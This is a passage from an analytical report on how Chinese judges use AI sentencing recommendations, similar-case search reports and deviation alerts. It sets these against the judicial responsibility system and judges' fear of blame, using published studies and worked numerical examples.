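There appears to be no published interview study on whether Chinese judges set aside suggested sentences because they could not explain them in a judgment. Liu's article is a legal argument about opacity and contains no data from judges. Wu and Lin's observations about anchoring concern prosecutors, whose job differs from that of judges.

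A sceptic could also reply that judges rarely explain their sentences in detail. In one sample of 75 Chinese criminal judgments, only 27 gave sufficient reasons for the sentence. Many judgments simply list the circumstances, cite the law and state the term. On this view, a judge who can impose 10 months without explaining why it was not 12 should have little difficulty following a software suggestion that comes without reasons.

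The courts' incentives help explain this brevity. *刑事裁判文书说理的困境与出路* (2017), a study of reasoning in criminal judgments, observes that courts evaluated their work for legality and harmony but neglected whether it was reasonable. They rewarded good judgments without penalising bad ones, and emphasised the power of court presidents and division heads to approve cases over judges' power to decide them. A judge who needs such approval may be unable to write down the real reason for a sentence, or may not know it.

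The reply is strong for written judgments, where opacity may even make a recommendation harder to reject, the opposite of its expected effect. In a plea-leniency case, a judge who accepts the prosecutor's recommendation of 14 months can write that it is appropriate, but one who prefers 10 months has to show why it should not stand. The judge therefore needs reasons mainly for departing from the number, and those reasons are harder to find without knowing where it came from.

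But a judge who writes little can still answer questions. A colleague on the panel can ask why the sentence is 14 months and, if the answer is the defendant's unemployment, object before the court issues the judgment. If the number comes from software that nobody in the room understands, the colleague has no reasons to examine. Replacing a judge's brief reasons with an unexplained number therefore removes this chance to object, even if the final judgment reads the same. Wu and Lin add that officials may blame the software when a sentence turns out to be wrong.

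A system could give judges reasons they can repeat by showing them past sentences instead of a prediction. Cai Xilei (蔡曦蕾, 2023), in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案*, proposes a database of this kind to support the sentencing guidelines, drawing on systems in countries such as Canada, Australia and Japan. Judges could see the most similar cases, the circumstances in each and how the sentences were distributed. In the theft case, the judge might learn that most comparable defendants received between 8 and 12 months and that those who received 14 had stolen from several victims. The judge could check that reason against the file and write it into a judgment, although it would still lack whatever the old judgments left out.

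### Writing down a first view

Wu and Lin suggest requiring judges to form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. If the court's platform hid the output until the judge had entered a sentence, the judge could not start from the software's number. The judge would also see any later change to that sentence and have to decide whether there was a good reason for it.

With such a record, a court could measure how much judges rely on the suggestions, which it cannot do from acceptance rates. Psychologists who study advice calculate reliance by dividing how far a person moves toward the advice by the gap between their first view and the advice. A judge who writes 10 months, sees a suggestion of 14 and imposes 12 has moved two of a possible four months, a reliance of 50 percent. A court could also test whether hidden reasons matter by showing some judges only the number and others the number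 with its main reasons, then comparing how far each group moved.

Nobody appears to have tried the proposal in a Chinese court. It could fail if busy judges type in any number to unlock the screen, or if others become attached to their first view and ignore a suggestion that would have corrected a mistake.

Plea-leniency cases pose a harder problem, because the judge will usually have read the prosecutor's recommendation before writing anything. If that recommendation came from the 206 system, the 14 months that the judge records as an independent view may have come from the software. To prevent this, prosecutors would also have to record a first view, before seeing the system's number and before negotiating with the defendant.

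## Personal responsibility for wrong judgments: how fear of blame affects reliance

A record of the judge's first view would also let anyone who reopened the file see whether a mistake came from the judge or the software. Chinese judges have reason to care about this, because they answer for their judgments for life under rules known as the judicial responsibility system. Its slogan is that those who hear a case should decide it, and those who decide it should bear the responsibility.

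### What counts as a wrongful judgment

The Supreme People's Court set out the main rules in a 2015 opinion. Judges are liable if they deliberately break the law in handling a case, or if their gross negligence leads to a wrong ruling with serious consequences. The opinion's examples include taking bribes, forging evidence, hiding important facts from the panel, and getting the operative part of a judgment wrong through gross carelessness.

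A wrong result is not enough by itself to make a judge liable. In *法官责任的层次及展开*, a study of judges' liability, Ding Lianghua (丁亮华, 2024) argues that a case is a "wrongful case" only if a court changed the judgment on retrial, after it became final. A reversal on appeal doesn't count, because the first ruling had not yet taken effect. Ding considers negligence gross if ordinary care, or even less, would have prevented the error. Ding also cites critics who object that some courts have treated every reversal as a wrongful case.

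The 2015 opinion excuses a judge who read the law differently from the retrial court, if the judge can reasonably explain that reading in professional terms. It makes a similar allowance for disputed facts. It also excuses errors that came to light through new evidence, resulted from a party's own conduct, or arose because the law or policy later changed. A judge who imposed 14 months for a theft would probably be excused if a retrial court preferred 10, provided the judge could explain the longer sentence. Explaining it is harder if the number came from software that gives no reasons.

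Responsibility "for life" means that judges can still be disciplined after they change jobs, resign or retire. Ding notes that the usual time limits still apply to criminal prosecution.

### What a judge can lose

The court's disciplinary office investigates first. A provincial committee then holds a hearing and decides by a two-thirds majority whether the judge broke the rules. The court chooses the penalty. Under the 2015 opinion, a judge can face suspension, delayed promotion or dismissal. The court can also remove the judge from the quota, the limited group of staff who may decide cases. Suspected crimes go to the criminal authorities.

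Judges can also face penalties for much smaller failings. Fan's *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* (2024), a study of how courts manage their judges, describes a separate liability for slips in drafting, procedure or citation that leave the result correct. At a lower level, performance reviews can cost a judge a bonus or slow a promotion. One court that Fan studied gave its judges targets for how often parties accepted a first ruling, asked for a retrial or complied voluntarily. Judges who missed the targets lost marks and could no longer win awards, so an appeal by the losing side could count against a judge even if the ruling was lawful.

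The everyday stakes may still be low. Fan interviewed court presidents, division heads and managers between October 2023 and July 2024. One said that judges who handled cases well earned about 1,000 yuan a year more than those who handled them badly, a difference the interviewee considered next to nothing. Honours often rotated among judges.

The most serious errors seem to be rare. According to the Supreme People's Court (SPC), retrials cleared 39 wrongly convicted people in 2025, down from 116 in 2021. Courts also reported taking action in 2025 against 995 local court staff who had abused their power over trials or enforcement. The SPC presents that figure as part of its fight against corruption, so it doesn't show how many judges faced action for honest mistakes.

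### How the pressure feels

The best account of how judges experience these rules is Xin He's *Pressures on Chinese Judges under Xi*. It draws on interviews with 17 judges and three former judges who had become lawyers. They had worked in different regions and at different levels of court, and five were vice-presidents of intermediate courts. The article does not name the interview sites or give dates, but Xin He presented an early version in September 2020, so the interviews predate the SPC's rules on AI. They are also not about software.

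Xin He writes that old cases "sleep like time bombs". A litigant's petition, an inspection by a higher court or an unrelated investigation can bring one under review. The definition of a mistake is vague, and every complaint must receive an official reply. Litigants have complained about typing errors and about judges interrupting them. In Dong'an, Hunan, a judge was disciplined over a judgment with seven mistakes, including wrong names, places and gender. Judges also answer for their assistants' mistakes, and some interviewees thought their assistants were not good enough to rely on.

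Wang Lungang and Liu Sida did fieldwork in seven courts in southwestern China for *从实体问责到程序之治* (王伦刚、刘思达, 2016). According to Ding's summary, the courts threatened heavy punishment but applied it lightly, and held judges to account more for faulty procedure than for wrong results. The system made judges more careful about procedure without leading to arbitrary punishment. However, the fieldwork dates from the early days of the current reforms and covers only one region.

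Judges may have good reason to worry even if punishment is unlikely in any one case. Xin He reports that judges in the lowest courts commonly handle more than 300 cases a year. If each case had a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an investigation, a figure chosen only for illustration, a judge who handled 300 cases a year for 30 years would have a 59 percent chance of facing at least one investigation.

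### What the rules on AI add

In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court applied the same principle to software in its opinion on judicial AI. Under the opinion, AI output may serve only as a reference, however far the technology advances, and whoever decides a case bears the final responsibility.

Judges have the right to opt out of the software, but the same opinion allows superiors to use AI output as a reference when they supervise judges, and it encourages courts to develop warnings about unusual rulings. A division head may still ask a judge about a suggested sentence that the judge dismissed.

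The SPC's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in the annual work report of 9 March 2026 that judges alone bear responsibility, and said that courts would develop AI "steadily and prudently". Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) called this a "red line" in its headline, but the passage in the work report is a single sentence and sets no penalty for a judge who relies too heavily on software.

Neither document settles whether following the software should count for or against a judge when a ruling is wrong. The situation can be compared to two that the 2015 opinion covers. If the adjudication committee overrules a panel and gets the case wrong, the committee members who voted for the result are responsible and the panel is not. If an assistant makes a mistake in work that the judge had a duty to check, the judge shares the responsibility. Software looks more like the assistant, because it has no vote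 and the 2022 opinion leaves the decision with the judge.

### Why fear can push either way

Suppose the judge in the theft case favours 10 months and the software suggests 14. The judge thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a later review would find 10 months wrong, and a 10 percent chance for 14 months. The two risks need not add up to 100 percent, because the law allows a range of sentences and both might be acceptable. Departing from the software also takes effort, since the judge may have to explain the choice to a superior. A judge who cared only about avoiding blame would depart if:

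*own error risk × penalty for own error + cost of explaining < software's error risk × penalty for following it into error*

If the penalty for a wrong sentence is 100 whether the judge follows the recommendation or departs from it, the expected penalty is 10 for following and 5 for departing. Departing also brings the burden of explaining, so the judge departs if that burden is less than 5. Fear of blame helps here because it pushes the judge toward the sentence that is less likely to be wrong.

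If superiors go easier on judges who followed the system, the penalty for following it into error might fall to 40. The expected penalty for following is then only 4, which is less than the 5 for departing, even if explaining a departure is no burden. The judge imposes 14 months despite believing that this sentence is twice as likely to be wrong as the alternative. This happens whenever the penalty for following the system into error is below 50, and at higher penalties too if explaining a departure is burdensome.

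Blame can also make judges reject good advice. Suppose the software's sentence has a 5 percent risk of being wrong and the judge's own has a 10 percent risk. Superiors set the penalty for a wrong sentence at 100, but raise it to 250 if the judge followed the software, because they think a judge who follows a machine has given up a duty. The expected penalty is then 12.5 for following the software and 10 for departing from it. If the burden of explaining the departure is less than 2.5, the judge rejects the better sentence.

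Harsher punishment doesn't by itself make judges more or less willing to follow software. In the first example, if both penalties rise to 1,000, the judge departs from the recommendation unless the burden of explaining is 50 or more. If both fall to 10, a burden of more than 0.5 is enough to make the judge follow it. A judge with little to fear may therefore follow the software to avoid having to explain a departure. If Fan's interviewee is right about the 1,000 yuan, this could happen in many routine cases.

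Even when the penalties are equal, judges might follow advice that is worse than their own judgment if departures attract more attention. Suppose superiors would discover half of all errors in rulings that depart from the software but only a fifth of those in rulings that follow it. With a penalty of 100 and the original error risks of 5% for departing and 10% for following, the expected penalty is 2.5 for departing and 2 for following. Chinese courts give some departures extra attention. Fan notes that a judge who doesn't follow the standard set by similar cases may have to bring in superiors, a judges' meeting or the adjudication committee.

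### Do judges reason this way?

Xin He's interviewees described pressure from officials, not advice from software, but their choices are a rough test of how fear of blame affects reliance. In one case, a buyer received cement worth 700,000 yuan and refused to pay. The law clearly favoured the seller, but the local Party official in charge of legal affairs hinted that the buyer should win. The judge tried to arrange a settlement, and the court's president then suggested waiting in case the official left the post. As the deadline for closing the case approached, the judge ruled for the seller and held a special session to explain the decision.

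A neighbouring court faced the same pressure in a related case and gave in. Investigators later discovered the interference while looking into the official over another matter, and the neighbouring court was reprimanded. Giving in had seemed safe but carried a risk of blame, as following software might. The judge who resisted put unusual effort into explaining the ruling, as the model would predict for someone who thought giving in was riskier.

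The cement case also shows a gap in the model, because the judge first tried to avoid ruling at all. Critics of the responsibility system, whose views Ding summarises, similarly argue that judges who fear a wrongful-case finding push parties to settle, pass decisions up to superiors or ask a higher court for guidance before ruling. A judge unsure whether to trust the software could do the same. Fear of blame would then mean that judges less often have to choose between the software's recommendation and their own view.

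The adjudication committee used to give judges one way to share blame. A judge told Xin He that the committee heard 5 to 10 percent of civil and commercial cases before the reforms, but now heard only a few a year. The SPC had narrowed the kinds of case the committee could take, so the drop doesn't show that judges had become happier to decide alone. Judges who have lost this protection might turn to software for it, but none of the interviews tests that idea.

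Wu and Lin provide the most direct support for the worry that fear of blame leads judges to follow software. Drawing on fieldwork in Shanghai, they write that the complexity of the 206 system creates "a perfect excuse for passing the buck" after a sentencing error, whether to the algorithm, its developer or another official who relied on it. But they don't quote a judge who used this excuse or a superior who accepted it. Judges would expect the excuse to reduce their penalty only if they believed an investigator would accept it, and the SPC's rules give them little reason to believe that.

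The evidence that fear of blame leads judges to reject software recommendations is even weaker. Without interviews on whether judges set aside recommended sentences they cannot explain, the argument rests only on what the rules give judges reason to do.

### If the software is wrong

There appears to be no publicly known Chinese disciplinary case in which a judge was accused of relying on software or cited that reliance as a defence. Such cases may exist, since courts handle much of the disciplinary process internally. Until one becomes public, judges have to guess how investigators would treat reliance on software.

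In a September 2026 commentary, *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, Chen Bing and Xu Qidi (陈兵、徐启迪) of Nankai University argue that neither judges nor lawyers should escape responsibility by saying that AI generated the error. As an example of a sanction, they cite a New York federal court's 2023 decision to fine two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They also argue that a judge who merely signs the machine's conclusion has not really decided the case. In their view, a judge must be able to understand the basis for the output, check the key facts and law, and reject the suggestion if necessary. The commentary is an opinion, not a disciplinary rule.

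The 2015 opinion would probably lead to a similar distinction between judges who check the software's output and those who don't. Suppose one judge copies a statute that the software made up, and the error causes serious harm. Looking up the statute would have taken a minute, so an investigator could well call this gross negligence. Another judge accepts the suggested 14-month sentence after checking the value of the stolen goods and reading several comparable judgments. If a retrial court later reduces the sentence, this judge can give a professional explanation and should be excused.

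Such checking becomes harder as software does more of the work. In May 2026, Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court and three research institutions published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, a guide to AI agents, which are programs that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The guide warns that poorly controlled agents could seriously damage the responsibility system and hollow out judges' core powers. If an agent selects the evidence, finds the cases and proposes a sentence, a judge who reviews only the last step may miss an earlier mistake but would still be answerable for it.

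## Mandatory similar-case searches: checking a ruling or defending one already decided

Judges may have to answer for a ruling years later, so earlier judgments with the same outcome are useful to them. They can look for these during the compulsory similar-case search, in force since 31 July 2020, and must put the results on file. The search can help a judge check whether a planned ruling is sound. It can also provide defensive cover, meaning protection from criticism for a ruling reached on other grounds. The file may not show which purpose the search served.

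### What the rule requires

The SPC issued the rule on 27 July 2020 as a set of guiding opinions. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor, a judge must search when:

- someone proposes sending the case to a meeting of professional judges or to the adjudication committee;
- the legal rule for the case is unclear, or courts apply conflicting ones;
- the court's president or a division head orders a search as part of supervising the case;
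- other circumstances call for it.

The duty to search therefore applies mainly to hard cases and to cases that superiors are already watching. China Justice Observer's *SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System* (2022) reports that in November 2021 the SPC expanded the list of its own cases that require a search. The expanded list includes the "four types of cases" that superiors may supervise.

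The rule ranks past judgments in four tiers:

1. Guiding Cases;
2. other model cases that the SPC has published, and the SPC's own judgments;
3. reference cases published by the province's high court, and that court's judgments;
4. judgments of the court one level up and of the judge's own court.

The judge starts at the top tier and may stop at the first one that yields a similar case. Below the top tier, judgments from the past three years take priority. As Sixth Tone pointed out soon after the rule appeared, it's unclear whether a four-year-old judgment from a high court outranks a newer one from an intermediate court.

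A judge who finds a similar Guiding Case must follow it, unless it conflicts with a later law or SPC interpretation. The judge may consult cases from the other tiers but doesn't have to follow them. But the judge can cite even a Guiding Case only among the reasons for a judgment, not as its legal basis.

Few searches are likely to find a case the judge must follow. Lu Xu, in *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System*, counts only 229 Guiding Cases by May 2024. In 2020, the busiest year, courts referred to them in 2,215 cases, or about one in 13,000. Supreme People's Court Monitor reports that since 2024, judges who run a similar-case search have also had to search the People's Court Case Database. That database is also small, with 4,338 edited cases at the time of the report.

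The judge must describe the search in the trial report (an internal memorandum on the case) or in a separate search report. Either document must state the platform, the search method, the results and what the judge did with them. The SPC's 2021 rules for its own judges also require the report to present the results objectively, comprehensively and accurately. But a judge may stop searching after finding a similar case, so a report can be complete even when the search was very short.

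Parties and prosecutors can also submit cases. If they cite a Guiding Case, the court must state in its judgment whether it followed the case and why. It can respond to any other case less formally, for example by explaining its view at the hearing. Susan Finder, who runs Supreme People's Court Monitor, suspected that judges would prefer to answer orally to reduce their risk under the judicial responsibility system.

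### What 10,105 judgments reveal

In the largest study of this practice, Xu, a law lecturer at Lancaster University, collected 10,105 judgments from the SPC's public website between November 2021 and January 2022. Of these, 4,794 mentioned Guiding Cases and 5,311 mentioned similar-case searches. Xu removed irrelevant results from the second group and combined linked judgments, including at least 92 rulings against one property developer. This left 2,883 separate cases or series of cases.

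Parties raised the subject in 2,626 of them, or 91 percent. The courts responded as follows:

| What the court did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied similar cases | 171 | 5.9% |
| Searched and found no similar cases | 7 | 0.2% |
| Searched but did not apply the cases found | 79 | 2.7% |
| Answered a party's submission but did not apply the cases | 168 | 5.8% |
| Gave no response to a party's cases or request for a search | 2,458 | 85.3% |

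The 171 cases in the first row are the closest the study comes to counting searches that shaped a ruling. In each, the court wrote approvingly about past cases, but it might have reached the same result without them. The 79 cases in the third row are some evidence of honest searching, because a judge who wanted only support would have little reason to mention past cases that didn't provide it. But some of these judges may have mentioned them to answer an argument.

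These percentages don't cover all similar-case searches, because judges can search without mentioning it in the judgment, as an intermediate court in Gansu has pointed out. Judgments that do mention a search almost never identify the cases it found, so outsiders can't check whether those cases were similar or whether the judge passed over others. By some estimates, the website had as many as 70 percent of judgments for certain years and regions, but the share fell below 10 percent in some areas of law from around 2021.

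In a few judgments, the search clearly supplied something the judge needed. One local court looked up the daily amount that courts in its city usually awarded for the loss of use of a lorry, which spared the parties the cost of proving it. The judge probably had no figure to defend before searching. Another court took facts about a married couple's finances from earlier lawsuits over a different debt.

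Xu's results for Guiding Cases look more like selective use. In the 806 cases left in that group, courts cited a Guiding Case on their own initiative 173 times. Parties cited one in 622 cases, and courts did not respond in 524 of them, despite their duty to do so. Courts responded in the other 98 and followed the Guiding Case in 24 of those.

Courts were also much more willing to use some Guiding Cases than others. Guiding Case 24 concerns a pedestrian whose brittle bones made an injury from a traffic accident worse, and it bars the insurer from paying less for that reason. Courts raised it on their own initiative 101 times. Guiding Case 23 allows buyers to claim punitive damages for a product they knew was defective. Courts raised it on their own initiative only three times, and ignored it in 72 of the 81 cases in which parties cited it.

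This pattern would arise if judges cited past cases only when they found them helpful, as Xu concludes they do. But the courts' silence may partly reflect poor citations. Most of the judgments Xu first collected for this group referred to "guiding cases" that were not official Guiding Cases. Traffic accidents that fit Guiding Case 24 are also very common, which gives courts more occasions to raise it.

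### Who reads the search report

The most detailed account of search reports comes from Yuan Ye, who interned at an SPC circuit court in 2018, a district court in Shenzhen in 2021 and the Shanghai Financial Court in 2022. Yuan writes in Supreme People's Court Monitor that courts expect a report in almost all cases. The report goes to the panel and to any judges' meeting or adjudication committee that discusses the case. The parties never see the report, which is then kept in the closed section of the case file and travels with the case to an appeal or retrial.

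A search report reaches the people who might later criticise the judge, but not the losing party, who has the strongest reason to look for cases the report left out.

Most search reports reproduce the reasoning of each past case without analysing how it applies to the current one, and Yuan says readers struggle to see how the cases are connected. A superior can confirm from such a report that the judge did the search, but cannot easily tell whether the past cases support the ruling.

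Judges also have a reason to prefer cases that agree with them. Under the SPC's 2021 rules for its own judges, a panel whose proposed ruling conflicts with a Guiding Case or with the SPC's judgments in similar cases must suggest sending it to a judges' meeting. Yuan reports that these meetings are generally very cautious about approving a departure. A panel avoids this extra review if its search report contains only cases that support its ruling.

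A proposal by Gu Peidong would strengthen this incentive. Judges who follow certain model cases would normally be free to decide without internal supervision, while those who depart from them would face a review. This would encourage judges to take good model cases seriously, but it would also reward them for finding one that matches a decision they had already made.

Appeal courts seem to care more about whether a judge searched for similar cases than about what the judge did with the results. Guo Feng, a former SPC judge quoted by Supreme People's Court Monitor, calls Guiding Cases "de facto binding", but Xu found no judgment in which an appeal court overturned a ruling expressly because the lower court had failed to follow one. Some appeal courts did send cases back because the lower court had not done this search. A judge worried about appeals is therefore safer with a search report on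 file, whatever the report contains.

These incentives make it likely that some Chinese judges use the search report to defend a ruling they have already decided on. Published interviews do not establish how many do this, or how many leave out unhelpful cases.

Yuan's best example could support either view. In a complicated 2018 retrial, a judge's assistant wrote a memorandum that proposed a result and cited several high court rulings in its favour. She also cited a contrary ruling from another of the SPC's circuit courts and rebutted it point by point, so the judges learned of a serious obstacle to the conclusion she was arguing for. An SPC judge later told Yuan that a leader of the same circuit court had ordered all judges and assistants to attach a list of similar cases to such memoranda. A list takes much less thought than a rebuttal, and it can leave out a contrary ruling without anyone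 noticing.

### Searching without being told to

The voluntary use of past cases that Gu described in the 2018 article looks more sincere. Gu explains that Chinese statutes leave many gaps, and that seeing how another court dealt with a similar problem is easier than working out how the statutes apply to complicated facts. A past judgment can show a judge how to define the disputed points, treat the evidence and word the reasons, as well as what result to reach. Judges can learn the current state of opinion even from contradictory judgments.

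According to Gu, judges who learn from a past case usually adopt its reasoning without citing it, because they are expected to base rulings on statutes. If so, many of the most influential searches went unmentioned in the judgments Xu counted. Xu cites research using linguistic analysis which found that judges rely on Guiding Cases without citing them far more often than they cite them.

Gu reasons from the incentives of judges and parties, without interviews or counts of how often judges search. The searches may also have been less voluntary than they sound. Gu quotes an SPC rule, already in force when the article appeared, requiring the judge in charge of a case to search for similar cases and write a report. Yuan, who was working at the SPC that year, did not think searches were compulsory yet, but saw some judges and assistants doing them anyway.

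Some of those searches are hard to explain as protection against criticism. One SPC judge with a novel case knew that China had no judgments on the issue and asked all the interns in the court to look for American ones. American cases have no official standing in China and would offer little such protection, so the judge was presumably looking for ideas. At the district court in Shenzhen, Yuan felt comfortable consulting judgments from a neighbouring district court, although these fall outside the SPC's four tiers.

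Judges can look to past cases for guidance and protection at the same time. Gu writes that past cases guide judges' thinking and support their arguments, and that personal responsibility has made judges more careful and increased the demand for such support. In the 2022 article, Gu explains that court leaders, who can no longer sign off on most judgments, recommend past cases to judges and evaluate rulings against them. A judge who follows a recommended case may have found it persuasive or may be doing what a superior wants.

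### Why one supporting case proves little

In Chen's lawsuit against Liu, the judge has to decide whether 200,000 yuan was a loan or an investment in a noodle shop. Suppose the judge has already decided it was an investment, a result courts reached in 30 percent of comparable cases. If the judge draws five of those cases at random, the chance that at least one supports the ruling is about 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). With 20 cases, it is 99.9 percent.

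A judge who reads the cases one at a time will need to read 3.3 on average to find one that agrees with the ruling. At three minutes per case, the search takes only about ten minutes.

If the judge had decided that the money was a loan, as courts did in the other 70 percent of cases, five random cases would include at least one supporting ruling 99.8 percent of the time. The judge can therefore expect to find support for either result, and a superior who sees one supporting case learns almost nothing about which result most courts would reach. Even if only 5 percent of courts had reached the judge's result, 20 random cases would include at least one supporting ruling 64 percent of the time.

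A superior would learn much more from a report that included every case the judge had drawn. If 30 percent of all cases support a view, at least four of five cases drawn at random would support it only 3 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent of the time if 70 percent of all cases support it.

Real searches aren't random, so a judge who wants support has a better chance of finding it than these figures suggest. The judge can try different keywords or switch databases, and Yuan writes that nobody would really care which database a case came from. But courts in one area may agree with each other more than courts across the country do, particularly if they answer to the same appeal court. A judge in Xu's study wrote that rulings of the intermediate court directly above had a "weak, latent binding force". If that court has always treated such payments as loans, Chen's judge may find no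 local support for calling one an investment.

### How a search for cover can expose a weak ruling

A judge who searches only for support can still learn from failing to find it. If 5 percent of courts share the judge's view, a random sample of five cases will contain no support 77 percent of the time. The judge can keep looking, but the failed search suggests that the ruling is unusual. The search also begins with the highest-ranking cases, so the judge may find a contrary SPC judgment that would be risky to omit.

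A search report also protects a judge only if it holds up when a superior checks it. If a superior draws five cases on the dispute between Chen and Liu, there is a 99.8 percent chance that at least one contradicts the judge's ruling. The judge in charge is responsible for the accuracy of the search, so a one-sided report could attract criticism. A cautious judge might therefore try to answer the contrary case, as the SPC assistant did, and might discover that the contrary case is right. Fear of blame would then improve the search, even if the judge had begun it only for protection.

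This works only if superiors check the reports and contrary cases are hard to disregard, and neither is certain. Reports that merely reproduce past reasoning are slow to check, and busy superiors may not try. Xu found that courts could disregard even a Guiding Case with a single sentence saying that its facts were different. Courts have reduced compensation by as much as 80 or 90 percent for accident victims with serious illnesses, despite Guiding Case 24.

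A search report written to defend a decision already made can also affect the outcome by influencing the people who read it. Suppose an adjudication committee leans towards calling Chen's payment a loan, then changes its mind after seeing the judge's list of cases. The committee has relied on the search, even though the judge who ran it did not.

### Telling a check from a defence

Researchers can't tell whether a judge used a search to check a ruling or to defend it just from whether the search came before or after the judge formed a view. The rule requires a search when someone proposes sending a case to a committee, and by then the panel may well have a result in mind. A judge who drafts first and searches later may still be willing to change the draft.

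Drafts of rulings saved before and after the search would be better evidence of how judges use it. If judges who found mostly contrary cases revised their rulings much more often than those who found mostly supporting ones, they would be using the search as a check. Judges who kept their rulings and left the contrary cases out of their reports would be using it to defend what they had already decided.

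Researchers with access to search logs could also rerun the searches. If 30 percent of the similar cases on the judge's screen supported the ruling but 90 percent of those in the report did, the judge probably chose them because they supported it. Researchers could look at where the judge stopped searching, too. A judge looking for guidance might stop at a clear case on either side, while one defending a ruling already decided would tend to stop at the first case that agreed with it.

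The two explanations also differ on when judges would search voluntarily. If Gu is right, judges should search in hard cases even when nobody will read a report. If judges mainly want to protect themselves from criticism, they should search mostly when a superior or committee will see the results. To test this, researchers would have to compare equally difficult cases, because superiors pay more attention to difficult ones.

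Courts could make selective reports easier to detect by letting the parties respond to them. Gu proposes that judges rely on a Guiding Case or model case only after the parties have debated it, so that judges alone don't control how it is used. If Chen could read a report that listed only rulings in favour of investment, Chen's lawyer would have good reason to look for the 70 percent of rulings it left out.

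## Alerts about unusual rulings: when ignoring the software is costly

A judge who writes a search report can leave out cases that conflict with the ruling. Deviation alerts are harder to avoid because the software checks the draft ruling, and in some courts the warning also goes to a superior.

### From a draft to a warning

Suppose again that the judge favours 10 months for a theft and the software predicts 14. This four-month gap would trigger an alert about the draft judgment if Jiangsu's High People's Court set its threshold at three months, but not if it set it at five. A judge who gets an alert can change the sentence or keep it and, in some courts, explain why.

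Jia, the president of Shanghai's High People's Court, gives the most detailed account of how a court builds its alerts. A judge notices a recurring problem and writes a rule for spotting it. A team turns the rule into a model, runs it on the court's past cases and checks every case the model flags. If the model is accurate enough, other courts in the city test it too. The team can then embed the model in the case-handling system, where it runs whenever a case reaches a certain stage, such as filing, hearing or closing.

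The team chooses who receives the alert, which may be the judge, the division head or the court's president. Judges who receive one have to respond by a deadline. The team tracks how many alerts the model sends and how often recipients find them helpful. It has to improve or withdraw a model that sends alerts too often, hardly ever sends them or gets poor ratings. By June 2024, Shanghai's courts had proposed more than 6,000 uses for such models, built 1,390 models and embedded more than 320.

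Many of Jia's examples concern mistakes rather than unusual outcomes. One model checks how a judgment states an interest rate. Another checks whether separate judgments from the same traffic accident together exceed the compulsory insurance limit. A judge can check such an alert against the file and has little reason to resent it if it is right. It is harder to settle whether a sentence is too lenient, because the law allows a range of penalties.

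### Which courts use alerts

Jiangsu has the clearest documented case of an alert about a ruling's outcome. Shanghai's alerts about flaws are also well documented, and the tender for the second phase of its digital court confirms that the project began in 2023 with supervision and warnings about defects. Fan's *被敞视的法官* (2024), a study of how digital systems expose judges to supervision, mentions another Shanghai system with 23 alert points and one in Taizhou, Zhejiang, with 60 risk indicators and red, yellow and blue warnings. Most of these descriptions come from the courts, so they are good evidence of what the courts built, but not of how often judges get alerts or what they do next.

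Most of the evidence from elsewhere concerns plans. The Diplomat (2019) reported only that some courts "have tried to develop" warnings about abnormal judgments. Five years later, Xiao, Ji and Niu, from Shanghai's Hongkou court, were still proposing that software that recommends similar cases should also warn when a ruling deviates from them. Fan describes software that warns superiors when a draft judgment departs greatly from a model built on similar cases, but doesn't name a court that uses it.

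### "Algorithm-watching-person"

Jiajun Luo, a legal scholar at New York University, makes the strongest claims about alerts in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026). Luo writes that some platforms propose corrections automatically, and that judges must justify a deviation to the court's leaders before going ahead. One provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo argues that this creates a presumption against independent reasoning.

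Luo also reports that judges at a court in Jiangsu said their platform offered "multiple-choice justice". They were talking about software that drafts whole judgments, not deviation alerts. The drafting software left them little room to add their own views.

The published account describes Luo's methods only as "fieldwork and document analysis", without naming the courts or giving dates or the number of interviews. It is evidence that some courts demand a justification, but it doesn't show how many do or how often superiors accept the judge's reasons.

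Fan suggests why alerts might matter even when they rarely go off. Superiors used to see a judge's work mainly when the judge submitted a draft or a report. Now they share a platform with the judge and can look at the work at any stage without the judge knowing. Fan compares this to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching and so police themselves.

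Courts call this kind of supervision "silent" because nothing happens as long as the judge stays within the preset standards. A judge might go a year without an alert and still write every draft with the threshold in mind, in which case counting alerts would miss most of their effect.

Fan accepts that digital supervision has benefits but worries about the kind of consistency it produces. Two judges may impose the same sentence because the same principle applies to both cases, or because both want to avoid a warning. Fan reasons that a judge who wants good performance scores does best by using less discretion and meeting the formal standard. The argument is theoretical, based on policy documents and legal philosophy rather than interviews. However, Jia, who considers the change an improvement, cites Fan's article and agrees that the platform now monitors judges and that answering alerts is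 part of their daily work.

*Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) examines two platforms that the judiciary had selected as models, one from Jiangxi's High People's Court and one from the intermediate court in Yibin, Sichuan. Both look for the "four types of cases" that superiors may supervise. The Yibin platform sends each such case to a court leader, who must choose a measure from a list or decline to act, and it records the choice or the failure to respond. This record gives a division head a reason to ask the judge about a flagged case even if the division head thinks the case is fine.

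The Yibin platform can also freeze a case if the judge breaks a procedural rule, for example by missing a deadline. The judge must then report to a superior, who can unfreeze it. Shanghai's alerts are milder, since they run alongside the case-handling system without interfering with it. A judge there who ignores alerts can still face a "double investigation" by the court, covering both the case and the judge's conduct, but only if the judge also seriously violates the law or procedure and causes a major error.

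Papagianneas relied mainly on official reports and court documents, and says these sources cannot show how judges behave or how they try to avoid surveillance.

### Must judges explain every rejection in writing?

In 2022, the EurAsian Times reported that judges in China had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. It linked this system to a paper by engineers working on the SPC's smart courts. *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen's story in the South China Morning Post that year, covered the same paper and reported that AI had a role in every verdict.

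*A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) lists software that catalogues files, recommends laws and similar cases, helps to draft documents and corrects errors in judgments. It also states that the systems reach every judge's desktop, but the Chinese text mentions no duty to consult AI in every case or to explain a rejection.

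A single national procedure seems unlikely, because the paper describes tens of thousands of systems that local courts build and run separately. The coverage also exaggerated at least one other result. The engineers credit the systems with reducing judges' clerical work by more than 30 percent, but Chen reported a cut of over a third in their average workload.

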